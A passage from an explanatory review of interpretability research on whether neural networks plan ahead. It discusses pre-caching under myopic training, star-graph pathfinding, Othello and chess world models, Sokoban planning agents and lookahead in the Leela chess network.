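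Wu and colleagues first confirmed that pre-caching can occur, using their stream of random numbers. With probability p, the correct answer was the sum of the sines of the previous ten numbers; otherwise, it was the current number. Ordinary two-layer networks had losses between 0.003 and 0.096, depending on p. Myopic networks had losses between 0.97 and 1.26, and always answering zero would give 1.26. Even when p was 0.01, so that a given sine had a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of never being needed, the ordinary network learned to compute it in advance. The probe evidence is less ambiguous than usual because a linear probe cannot calculate the sine from the number itself.

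Ordinary networks also did better at multiplication, solving 99% of problems with a four-digit and an eight-digit number, against 26% for myopic ones. The researchers then padded the numbers with extra zeros, which add positions but no information. On pairs of five-digit numbers, extra padding reduced the myopic network's accuracy from 39% to 5%, while the ordinary network's rose to about 99%. The researchers infer that the ordinary network was using the padding positions for intermediate calculations, though longer inputs may also have made it harder for the myopic network to attend to the right digits.

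The gap was much smaller on ordinary text. A 124-million-parameter network with the GPT-2 design, an early OpenAI language model, reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A network with no access to earlier positions reached 5.33. Myopic training therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. Wu and colleagues also trained a network to optimize the present prediction using past hidden states from the ordinary network. Its loss was 3.26, so preparing for later tokens had reduced the ordinary network's present accuracy very little.

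In Pythia, a family of open models, the gap grew with size from 70 million parameters to 2.8 billion, the largest size tested. These runs started from models that had already had ordinary training, so they measure the effect of switching to myopic training rather than of using it throughout. They still suggest that the GPT-2 result may not hold for today's far larger models.

### Why preparation is weaker than lookahead

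A successful probe shows that hidden states contain information about later text, and myopic training adds evidence about why it is there. But even a large myopia gap does not demonstrate lookahead, because a network can prepare for later text without changing what it outputs in the meantime. For example, if a network has just stored a sine for later use, changing that value would alter its later answers but not its current one.

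Lookahead can also occur where the myopia gap is zero. If a model writes "an" because it already represents "accountant", that representation improves the next prediction, so myopic training would reward it too. Under Wu and colleagues' classification it would be a breadcrumb, even though it represents a later word and influences the current one. The small gap in GPT-2 therefore does not rule out lookahead over short distances.

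The carrot couplet could involve both pre-caching and lookahead. At the line break, a representation of "rabbit" would do little to help the model predict "His", so storing it there would mostly be pre-caching. If that representation made the model more likely to write "starving" a few words later, that would be lookahead.

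## What do networks do when a path can be solved from the goal end?

Pathfinding puzzles are easier to study than couplets because each puzzle has a known answer that a short algorithm can find. Researchers can check the network's hidden states for every step of that algorithm. Nobody knows in advance what a network should compute to write a good couplet, so it is hard to say what to look for.

The usual puzzle is a star-shaped graph, in which several arms of equal length lead out from a centre. Suppose the centre is node 7, one arm runs 7→3→9→4, and the other runs 7→5→2→8. The prompt lists the connections in random order and then names the start and the goal:

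9→4, 7→5, 3→9, 2→8, 7→3, 5→2; start 7, goal 8

The network has to write the path 7, 5, 2, 8, from the centre (7) to the goal (8). Both 3 and 5 are connected to the centre, and a network working forwards can only choose between them by following the arms outwards. Working backwards from the goal requires no choices, because the only connection into 8 comes from 2, the only connection into 2 comes from 5, and 5 is next to the centre. The only hard step is therefore choosing 5 over 3, since the arm through 3 doesn't lead to 8, and after 5 the network only has to follow the connections.

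### A shortcut in training

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed this task to show that next-token training can fail to teach planning. During this training, the network predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have predicted different ones. When it predicts the 2, its input already contains the correct 5, so it only needs to find the connection that starts at 5. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's facial cues. The cheat works for every node after the first step, so the network could learn to trace an arm only from the token for that first step.

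They argue that one token is too little to learn from. Suppose that tracing an arm takes four operations and that the network could learn any of ten operations at each stage. Only one of the 10⁴ combinations reliably produces the right first step. A network with three correct operations does no better than one with none, so training cannot improve it gradually.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several networks on up to 200,000 graphs of the same shape with different node labels. These included GPT-2 Large, which was pretrained on ordinary text, and Mamba, which is not a transformer. The networks learned the training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs with d arms they found the right path about 1/d of the time, which is chance. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the networks nearly always followed the arm it began to the end, whether or not it led to the goal.

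The same networks learned the task easily when they had to write the path from the goal to the centre. In another experiment, the correct earlier nodes were hidden during training, so the network had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. In most cases it could not even learn the training graphs, but on some of the easier ones it succeeded and also solved new examples. On graphs with five arms, GPT-2 Large learned the nodes nearest the goal first, as it would if it were working backwards.

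### What makes the first step learnable

A milder change keeps the correct earlier tokens but also trains the network to predict the token after next. Unlike myopic training, it gives each position extra credit for helping with later predictions. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on graphs with two arms and five-node paths. With half a million training examples, the change raised accuracy from 50% to 100%, although the network still wrote one token at a time when tested.

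Blocking the cheat explains only part of the benefit of predicting extra tokens. Huang and colleagues also tested binary trees, where the path branches at every intermediate node and the previous node never determines the next. Ordinary training began to work on these trees as the data or the network grew, but predicting extra tokens still helped in most settings. It also helped with 3-SAT, a family of logic puzzles, where predicting seven tokens at once raised accuracy from 10% to 87%. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, accuracy rose only from 60% to 65%.

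The paper proves how the method works in a simplified two-layer network on paths of three nodes. Each prompt ends with the goal followed by the start node. To predict the goal as the token after next, the network has to learn to attend to the preceding token in its first layer. The list of connections also puts each node immediately before its successor, so the same attention pattern retrieves the middle node when applied where the goal appears in the list. The second layer then only has to find the goal in the list. Under ordinary training, early updates push the first layer away from this pattern, because the token before the start node is never the correct next step.

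The proof covers only paths that can be solved with a single lookup from the goal. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) excludes paths this short from its experiments because a network can solve them without lookahead, by returning the node next to the goal. However, Huang and colleagues found similar attention patterns in an eight-layer network that solved five-node paths.

Ordinary next-token training can also succeed if the puzzles change slightly. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) got small networks to learn the task by hiding some of the correct tokens, training on arms that branch, mixing arms of different lengths, or naming a random node on the arm as the target. Some of these changes leave the cheat available. Frydenlund argues that the changes work because they break the problem into smaller versions of itself. If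 the target is sometimes two steps from the centre and sometimes three, the network can learn to trace two steps first and then extend that to three.

In another of Frydenlund's experiments, networks had to write the first node of every arm next to the node at its end before giving the path. This requires following arms but not choosing between them, yet the networks solved the task in only 4 of 80 runs. They typically identified the first nodes and the end nodes but could not match them. Frydenlund concludes that the task is hard because it requires following an arm, and that researchers should not use the task to compare planning methods. None of the successful changes worked well on larger graphs.

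Xu and colleagues removed the cheat by asking each model only for the first step. They trained each model on arms of a single length, which removed the easier versions of the task that Frydenlund considers necessary. They recorded the longest arms on which a model did detectably better than chance.

| Model | Longest arm, in nodes beyond the centre |
|---|---|
| Eight-layer network trained from scratch | 3 |
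| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, fine-tuned on the task | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026 version), given examples in the prompt | 7 |

The researchers tested GPT-5.4 with written reasoning switched off and could not fine-tune it, so its result may understate what it could learn. The fine-tuned models failed completely when trained on arms of six nodes, but after training on shorter arms, the best of them performed above chance on arms of up to eight. They could carry out a longer trace than they could discover from the first step alone. When models were taught to write out the trace from the goal, 20 training updates were enough for arms of twenty nodes.

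### Working backwards inside the network

The clearest evidence of tracing back comes from Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*. They trained a six-layer autoregressive network to find the path from the root of a 16-node binary tree to a given leaf. It solved 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. Unlike the star graph, these trees have goals at many distances, and the remaining distance shrinks with every node the network writes. Frydenlund's explanation would therefore predict that ordinary training can succeed on them.

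In the star graph above, attention in the first layer copies the start of each connection to the position of its end, so the position of the 8 in "2→8" also contains the 2. The network also copies the goal, 8, to the last position of the prompt. In the second layer, attention at the last position finds the connection that ends in 8 and retrieves the 2. In the third layer, it finds the connection that ends in 2 and retrieves the 5. This is backward chaining, and a network with six layers can follow at most five connections this way.

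Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account by swapping attention head outputs between trees. If the third-layer head contributes only the node two steps above the goal, its output from another tree with the same node in that position should work equally well. The network kept almost all of its performance after such swaps for paths of up to five steps. This test gives evidence of what each head contributes, which a probe does not.

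For longer paths, the network traces partial paths from several other nodes in parallel. It stores them at positions it no longer needs, such as commas, and joins them to the path from the goal. Replacing the stored states had no effect when the goal was up to four steps away and little effect at five, but a significant effect beyond that.

The network also has a fallback that the researchers call "one-step lookahead". It favours children of the current node that have children of their own, since a leaf cannot lead to a distant goal. This is closer to a rule of thumb than to lookahead, because it does not establish which child leads to the goal.

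The analysis covers only prompts that list the connections from the leaves upwards, and the puzzles use different tokens for a node at the start and at the end of a connection. Other work suggests that this network is not the only one that traces back from the goal. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies a one-layer network that writes out its steps, and its solution is also to find the path from the goal to the root and then reverse it. When the small networks that Xu and colleagues trained succeeded with three or more arms, their attention was concentrated on the path between the goal and the centre. With two arms, it was evenly divided even when the networks succeeded. The researchers suggest that the network may follow one arm outwards and pick the other if the first does not reach the goal.

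### Growing sets of reachable nodes

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, found an algorithm that works on every node at once. At each node's position, the network stores the set of nodes reachable from that node. In the star graph, the set for 5 might first contain 5 and 2, and the set for 2 might contain 2 and 8. The next layer merges them, so the set for 5 now includes 8, the goal. Because each layer can merge two sets of similar size, the distance covered can double with each layer, whereas backward chaining from a single node adds one step per layer.

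Each position could instead store the nodes from which it can be reached. Saparov and colleagues treat both versions as the same algorithm. They looked for it in a network trained on puzzles designed to rule out simple shortcuts, by changing inputs and attention weights and tracing the effects. They found it in at least 92% of the examples at every distance they tested. However, the networks in their main experiments were not autoregressive in the way that language models are, because every position could attend to every other and the network produced only the next node.

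Accuracy depended heavily on the training graphs. A network trained on ordinary random graphs, which rarely require looking far ahead, scored 93% when it had to search four steps ahead and 26% at five. A network trained on a balanced mixture of distances scored at least 96% at every distance up to 20. But as the graphs approached 50 nodes, eight-layer networks almost never learned the task within the training budget. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, increasing the network's size from about 1 million to 60 million parameters did not reliably reduce the amount of training needed.

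Saparov and colleagues had networks write out a depth-first search, but this did not solve the problem of larger graphs either. Written steps had made Xu and colleagues' puzzles easy, and the difference may lie in the kind of steps. Tracing back along a star graph takes one lookup at a time, whereas a depth-first search also requires keeping track of the branches already tried.

### Networks that can write in any order

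An autoregressive network has to write the first step of a path before the rest. A discrete diffusion model starts with a blank answer and can fill in the positions in any order. Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, trained both kinds of model on star graphs, using nearly the same network for each. Both could learn the task, but as the graphs grew, the autoregressive model needed far more training examples.

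The diffusion models filled in the path from the goal to the centre. On graphs with junctions at both ends, they began in the middle and worked outwards. To test whether this order explained the diffusion models' advantage, Trainin and colleagues had both kinds of model write the path in reverse, and the two then needed similar amounts of data. They also needed similar amounts when both had to give only the first step, which prevented the diffusion models from writing the easier nodes first.

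Once the diffusion model has written 2 next to the 8, it can use the 2 to find the 5. This is constraint satisfaction, because each step fits a node to its neighbour in the visible context. The autoregressive model needs lookahead for the same puzzle because it writes forwards and has to complete the whole chain in its hidden states before it writes the 5.

Trainin and colleagues generated new puzzles throughout training and trained an autoregressive model to predict the graph description as well as the path. They found that this additional training signal was critical for the model. Its success shows that the failure Bachmann and Nagarajan observed is not inherent to autoregressive networks.

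### Training a network to look ahead

Noci and colleagues tried to give autoregressive networks some of the same flexibility. In their method, the network feeds hidden states back into its context, and training requires those states to predict the next several tokens. The states can attend to one another in both directions, so a prediction about a later token can change the prediction for the current one.

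Sudoku illustrates why this might help. In one small puzzle, the row and column of the first blank allow either 1 or 3. A later blank in the same row can only be 3, so the first must be 1. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two-layer networks trained from scratch. "Pause tokens" are extra placeholder positions that give the network more computation without training it to predict later tokens there.

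| Task | Next-token training | With pause tokens | With latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0 | 86.0 | 93.5 |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5 | 12.5 | 35.5 |
| ProsQA (which of two nodes is reachable) | 80.5 | 82.5 | 91.8 |
| Mazes | 18.5 | 19.5 | 21.5 |

The maze result is weak because the method solved only six more of the 200 test mazes than ordinary training did. The Sudoku gains are larger and do not seem to come from extra computation alone, since ordinary networks with up to 32 layers reached at most 82.4% on the small puzzles. Accuracy also fell in a version trained so that earlier hidden predictions could not use later ones, which suggests that information about later cells helps with the present cell. Adding the method to pretrained language models produced small or mixed gains, and none on Sudoku.

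### When tracing back counts as planning

A network can solve a "lookahead" task without simulating what follows each possible first step. In the star graph, backward chaining never has to visit nodes 3, 9 or 4, so a correct answer is no evidence that the network represented the consequences of starting with 3.

Tracing back still counts as lookahead if the network computes part of the path before writing it and uses the result to choose its present step. In the example, the network has to retrieve the 2, which lies between the present step and the goal, before it can find the 5, although it will write the 5 first. A later output therefore influences an earlier one. The exchanges of attention outputs in Brinkmann and colleagues' network are evidence for this kind of planning. Copying the goal from the prompt would not count as lookahead, because the goal is already in the context. Finding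 the middle node of a three-node path would not count either, since it takes one lookup from the goal, and neither would writing the path in reverse.

Search also requires the network to compare continuations. If the sets that Saparov and colleagues found ran forwards, the network could make this comparison by checking which neighbour's set contained the goal. If they ran backwards from the goal, the network could find the correct neighbour without comparing continuations.

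Rhyming adds a difficulty that these puzzles don't have. A pathfinding prompt names the node where the path must end, but "grab it" only limits the possible endings. A language model would have to choose "rabbit" before it could work back from it.

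## Do board-game networks represent future positions or only the present one?

A game transcript lists only the moves, unlike a pathfinding prompt, which lists every connection on the map. A network trained on transcripts therefore has to compute where the pieces are to determine which moves are legal. Several groups have found a representation of the board inside such networks. It describes the current position, which a network needs even if it never looks ahead.

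*MetaOthello* (2026), which defines a family of variants of the board game Othello, separates two rules that help to make the distinction precise. An update rule U turns a board and a move into the next board, and a validation rule V gives the legal moves on a board:

next board = U(move, present board), legal moves = V(present board)

To predict a legal move, a network has to take account of how the moves in the transcript changed the board, then apply the rules for legal moves to the resulting position. It would be looking ahead if it also worked out how a move that had not yet been played would change the board, and if that future position influenced its choice.

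### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can therefore change many squares, but the transcript records only the square where the new disc was placed.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer autoregressive network called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game as a list of squares, with no information about the board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games cannot explain this, because the error rate was only 0.02% when the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training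 data.

Li and colleagues trained small nonlinear probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best probes misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for probes on an untrained network. They then adjusted the network's hidden states at the latest move until the probe classified one square differently, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Counting both missing and illegal moves, the network made an average of 0.12 errors per board, against 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach (0.06 errors against 2.59), so the network was not simply recalling positions from training.

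*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the representation is simpler than it first appeared. A linear probe classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly when discs were labelled by whether they belonged to the player about to move instead of by colour. Adding a single vector per layer was enough to change a disc's owner in the network's representation, and reduced errors per board from 2.72 to 0.10. The paper also reported a direction that marks which discs the latest move has flipped.

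These interventions show that the representation causally affects the network's choice, which is one of the two requirements for lookahead. The other requirement, that it represent a future position, is not met because it represents the present board. Representing future positions would also do little to improve the network's predictions on its training data. As Nanda and colleagues note, each move in these games is chosen uniformly at random from the legal ones, so the best possible prediction depends only on the present board.

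### A chess network trained on human games

People choose chess moves with later positions in mind, so lookahead might help a network predict those moves. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained networks to predict the text of 16 million human games from the website Lichess, one character at a time. The larger network, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish. In a sample of 100 games, every one differed from all the training games by the tenth turn, so the network was not replaying games it had seen.

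Linear probes identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% in an untrained network. To test whether the network used this information, Karvonen found a piece the network was about to move, subtracted the vector for that piece from its hidden states and sampled new moves, leaving the transcript unchanged. The subtraction raised the share of moves that were legal on a board without the piece from 40.5% to 92%. Before the subtraction, most of the illegal moves were attempts to move the missing piece. In one example, the edit also made the positions of other pawns less distinct.

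The network also represents the skill of the players, which, like the board, it can infer from moves already made. A probe could tell games by strong players from games by weak ones 90.5% of the time, against 69.3% in an untrained network. Adding a "skill" vector raised the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves. Karvonen suggests that after a random opening the network predicts the moves of weak players, and that the vector may correct this. The result doesn't show that the network looks ahead, as strong human players do, because better rules of thumb would be enough to produce the improvement.

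### Rules for small parts of the board

Researchers examined individual neurons in Othello-GPT in 2024 and found that the network computes the board from many local rules. One neuron in the second layer responds when a player has just taken square A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "opponent's disc". The rule is sometimes wrong, because B4 or C4 may hold the player's own disc, and later layers have to correct the errors. It applies only to this part of the board, although the same pattern can occur elsewhere.

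Other neurons help to determine which moves are legal, including 610 that detect, almost perfectly, arrangements of discs that make one particular move legal. The researchers' best guess was that the network adds up many independent rules, though they could not exclude a single compact algorithm working alongside them. This is compatible with the usual account, described in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), in which the network updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Collections of local rules could carry out both steps.

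Late in the game, the network does not always compute the full board before the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which all 64 squares could be decoded correctly and the earliest at which the legal moves could. From about the thirtieth move onwards, the legal moves sometimes came first, and this became more common as the board filled up. An empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move as the game goes on, so the network may be able to find the legal moves without the full position. Editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its predictions in these late positions, which suggests that it uses the board as well as this shortcut.

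All of this fits constraint satisfaction. The rules take facts about past moves and settle what is allowed now.

### Boards that allow the same next moves

A network can produce legal moves with very little information about the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

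Now suppose the board has six rows. Column 3 holds two discs on one board and five on another, and no column is full on either. All seven moves are legal on both boards, but one more disc would fill column 3 on the second, so dropping two discs there in succession is legal only on the first. The difference between the boards doesn't affect which moves are legal next, but it matters two moves from now.

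A network that only keeps its next move compatible with the present position needs to compute which moves are legal. If two boards have the same legal moves, the network can merge their representations without making a mistake. Constraint satisfaction therefore predicts that it will tend to do so. Merging also causes no errors later, because after the next move the network can compute the new board from the longer transcript. A network that represented the position two moves ahead would have to represent the two boards differently.

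Vafa and colleagues devised two tests that cover more than the next move. The compression test checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after two move sequences that lead to the same board. A continuation counts as accepted if the network gives each of its moves a probability above 1%. The distinction test compares two different boards and is scored by recall and precision. Recall is the share of continuations legal only on the first board that the network also accepts only there. Precision is the share of continuations the network accepts only on the first board that are in fact legal only there. They applied these tests to two versions of Othello-GPT, and also measured how often each completed a legal game when random legal moves replaced some of its own.

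| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Legal games, no moves replaced | Legal games, 10% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human championships | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 100% | 5% |
| Random legal moves | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% | 97% |

The compression test may be too strict for the championship network. If two move sequences lead to the same board but suggest players of different skill, a good model should predict different next moves. But this doesn't explain why the network fails to complete legal games after a few unexpected moves. It had far less data than the other network, about 140,000 games including those held out for validation, and those games covered only the positions that strong players tend to reach.

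The random-move network's success is not evidence of lookahead, because the tests supply each continuation one move at a time. A network can pass by working out the current board after each move.

The same study includes a task that seems to require planning. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, with the start and destination given first. A network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places. But replacing 1% of its turns with random legal ones cut the share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% cut it to 8%. A network that planned from its current position on an accurate map should have recovered. The failure is stronger evidence against an accurate map than against lookahead, because the trained network could still have looked ahead along familiar routes. A network trained on random walks produced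 valid routes 97% of the time even with half of its turns replaced.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) later tested directly whether networks merge different Othello boards. The researchers gave each of a set of boards an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained an existing Othello network further on 100 examples. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and recorded how often the network gave different labels to different boards outside the training examples. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation, a transformer scored 0.625 for pairs of boards with different legal moves and 0.458 for pairs with the same legal moves. Four other kinds of network also separated boards less when their legal moves were the same.

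Vafa and colleagues also trained networks to output the whole board. Even when a network got some squares wrong, its board often had the same legal moves as the real one. They conclude that the networks recover "enough of" the board to calculate legal next moves, and they see the earlier analysis of local rules as support for this view.

The transformer only partly merges boards that have the same legal moves, though. Next-move training helped it learn other facts about the board, such as which colour has more discs. It reached 95.6% accuracy on that task, against 75.4% for a transformer that started from random weights. Its hidden states therefore contain more than the set of legal moves, even if it relies most readily on the distinctions that affect the next move.

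### Why a network keeps information it does not need yet

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain both the merging and its limits. They trained a new Othello network and compared squares that affect which moves are legal next with squares that don't. Probes recovered the irrelevant squares less accurately than the relevant ones at every layer, and the gap widened in the deeper layers. Accuracy on the irrelevant squares was still better than chance.

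The researchers then repeated the training run and divided the training signal for each square's representation into three parts. The direct part comes from predicting the next move. The pre-cached part comes from later predictions that use the stored information, as in the myopic training experiments on language models. The shared part arises because the network uses the same weights at every position, so a calculation learned at one point in the game also runs at others. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the influence of each part, where a positive value means that the part helped the representation develop.

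| Part of the training signal | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For the irrelevant squares, the direct influence is indistinguishable from zero, while the other two influences are positive. Much of the information about these squares seems to be a side effect of using the same weights throughout the game. A network can therefore distinguish two boards without computing anything about what will happen on them.

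Other recent papers differ on how good these board representations are. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and report up to 99% accuracy in matching their internal features to the board without supervision. They regard this as considerably stronger evidence than earlier studies had provided. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) reports weaknesses in chess networks, using adversarial sequences that try to lead a network into an illegal move. Networks trained on 16 million Lichess games at first seemed surprisingly robust, but the attacks succeeded much more often after openings of random legal moves, and more often still when those openings were longer. The paper suggests that the networks normally predict good moves and so stay close to familiar games. Both results concern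 whether a network tracks the present position correctly, and neither tests whether it represents a later one.

### Plans in a Sokoban player

Looking ahead is more useful to a network in Sokoban. The player moves around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so a careless push can leave a box stuck and make the puzzle impossible to finish.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays a puzzle with four boxes on an 8×8 grid. The network learned by trial and error from rewards, without a built-in simulator of the game. It is recurrent, meaning that it carries its hidden state from one step to the next, and it makes three updates to that state, called ticks, before each move. The hidden state is also laid out as a grid, with 32 numbers per layer for each square of the puzzle.

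The researchers trained linear probes to predict two facts about each square:

- the direction from which the player will next step onto it, if it ever does;
- the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, if it ever does.

These labels depend on what the player goes on to do, so the probes directly test for information about the future. Each probe read only the 32 numbers for its own square. The probes did far better than similar ones trained on the visible puzzle, which suggests that the network, rather than the probe, had computed the information. When the researchers drew the predictions for all the squares as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

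The routes grow over successive ticks. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, some extend forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and several grow at once. The network sometimes replaces an obvious but blocked route with a longer one, or reassigns a box to a different target. The researchers compare this process to parallel bidirectional search. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker than the evidence that plans exist, because it consists of selected examples.

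Extra time improves the network's plans. The researchers made the player stand still for the first five steps in each of 1,000 games, which gave the network 15 additional ticks of computation. As the ticks passed, the probes predicted its later behaviour more accurately. Early in training, the network began to solve more puzzles with extra time only once the probes could decode its plans reliably.

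To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares along the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. The intervention succeeded if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route. The table gives success rates in percent, with random vectors of similar size as a control.

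| Layer changed | Player's route, probe vectors | Player's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The visible puzzle was the same with and without the intervention, so the change in behaviour came from the altered representation of future moves. The researchers marked only the beginning of the long route, but in their examples the decoded plan continued along the rest of it, which suggests that the network had completed a new plan. Because they reapplied the "never" vectors at every step, the vectors could have repelled the player from each square of the short route as it came near, but that alone would not seem to explain why the plan continued along the unmarked part of the long route.

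### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found similar behaviour over longer distances. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports a plan representation that affects the network's behaviour and predicts its actions about 50 steps in advance. The plan becomes longer and better over the first few steps. At the start of a puzzle, the network sometimes walks in circles, which gives it more time to compute before it pushes a box. The paper shows that training rewards this behaviour.

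Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later explained part of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). They found that some parts of the hidden state, which they call path channels, each represent pushes in one direction. A high value at a square means that a box there will be pushed that way. Small sets of weights, called kernels, extend the path from square to square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, while negative values mark obstacles. The kernels encode how each action changes a position. In the notation used for Othello, the network has learned part of the update rule U and applies it to moves it has not made yet.

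Each kernel in the Sokoban network links only nearby squares, so a network can build a long plan out of local rules. The locality of Othello-GPT's rules is therefore not evidence against lookahead. Those rules fit constraint satisfaction because they compute the present board, whereas the Sokoban kernels compute future pushes.

### What carries over to language models

The Sokoban agents show that a network can learn to plan without a built-in planner, but their training differs from next-token prediction in ways that favour planning. They see the whole puzzle at every step, are rewarded for solving it, and can gain computing time by waiting. Othello-GPT has to infer the board from a transcript and is trained only to predict the next legal move.

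Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet that plays Sokoban, so the recurrent design may not be essential. They leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment. For language models, the Sokoban results are most useful as a positive control, a case where a method for detecting plans should find one. The chess network Leela is somewhat closer to a language model in one respect, because it has to choose its move in a single pass through its layers.

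## Does the chess network Leela consider the moves it will play later?

The chess program Leela Chess Zero consists of a neural network and a tree search that uses the network to explore possible continuations. The network can choose a move by itself, in a single pass. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the search and found evidence of lookahead on difficult puzzles. In these positions, the network seems to represent the move it will make after the opponent's reply, and this representation influences its current move.

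Researchers built most of the pathfinding networks to study planning, whereas Leela's developers trained it to win games. If Leela looks ahead, then lookahead can arise without a task designed to produce it. But Leela is not autoregressive, so it can move information between squares in ways that a language model cannot.

### A network that learned from a tree search

The version that Jenner and colleagues studied has 15 layers, each with 24 attention heads, and about 109 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares as a position, much as a language model treats a token, so every square has its own hidden state after every layer. After the last layer, the network computes a source vector and a target vector for each square. Pawn promotions aside, the score of a move depends only on the square where the piece starts (s) and the square where it lands (t):

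score of the move from s to t = source vector of s · target vector of t

The network converts these scores into probabilities for the legal moves. Jenner and colleagues guessed that earlier layers might store information about later moves in a similar way, on the squares those moves involve.

The training data came from games that an earlier Leela network played against itself with the help of tree search. Before each move, the search explored continuations, evaluated the positions it reached and returned most often to the moves that were turning out well. The new network then learned to predict how the search had divided its visits:

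target probability of a move = visits to that move / visits to all moves

The visits depend on positions several moves ahead, so the network has to predict the result of a search without running one. Lookahead would help, but so would a large collection of tactical patterns.

Strong play does not show which of these the network uses. In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues trained a different network to play without tree search and reported a rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, point out that the same system was rated only 2299 in a tournament against chess programs. The system's software also adds some lookahead outside the network by trying each legal move and having the network evaluate the resulting position, whereas Leela's network receives only the current board.

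### Puzzles that a weaker network cannot solve

Jenner and colleagues call the move Leela has to choose the first move, the opponent's reply the second, and Leela's next move the third. In the puzzle described earlier, the knight moves to g6, the pawn captures it, and the rook moves to h4, so the target squares of the first and third moves are g6 and h4.

The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from the website Lichess and looked for positions that simple patterns would not solve. As a stand-in for simple patterns, they used a much weaker Leela network with only 390,000 parameters. They kept a puzzle if it met three conditions:

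- the weak network gave each of the winning side's moves a probability of at most 10%;
- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%;
- the weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, which suggests that the reply was more or less forced.

About 22,500 puzzles remained. Cruz used the same puzzles but gives the weak network's two thresholds as 5% and 70%, so the exact filter is uncertain.

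Activation patching also requires an altered version of each board. The researchers generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept the changes that cut Leela's probability for the winning move below 10% but hardly lowered the weak network's. From these, they chose the one that altered the weak network's predictions least. On the resulting board, the winning move no longer works, for a reason the weak network does not detect.

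### Following the third move through the network

The researchers patched hidden states from the altered board into Leela's run on the original board, one square and one layer at a time. They measured the effect on the log odds of the winning move, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability.

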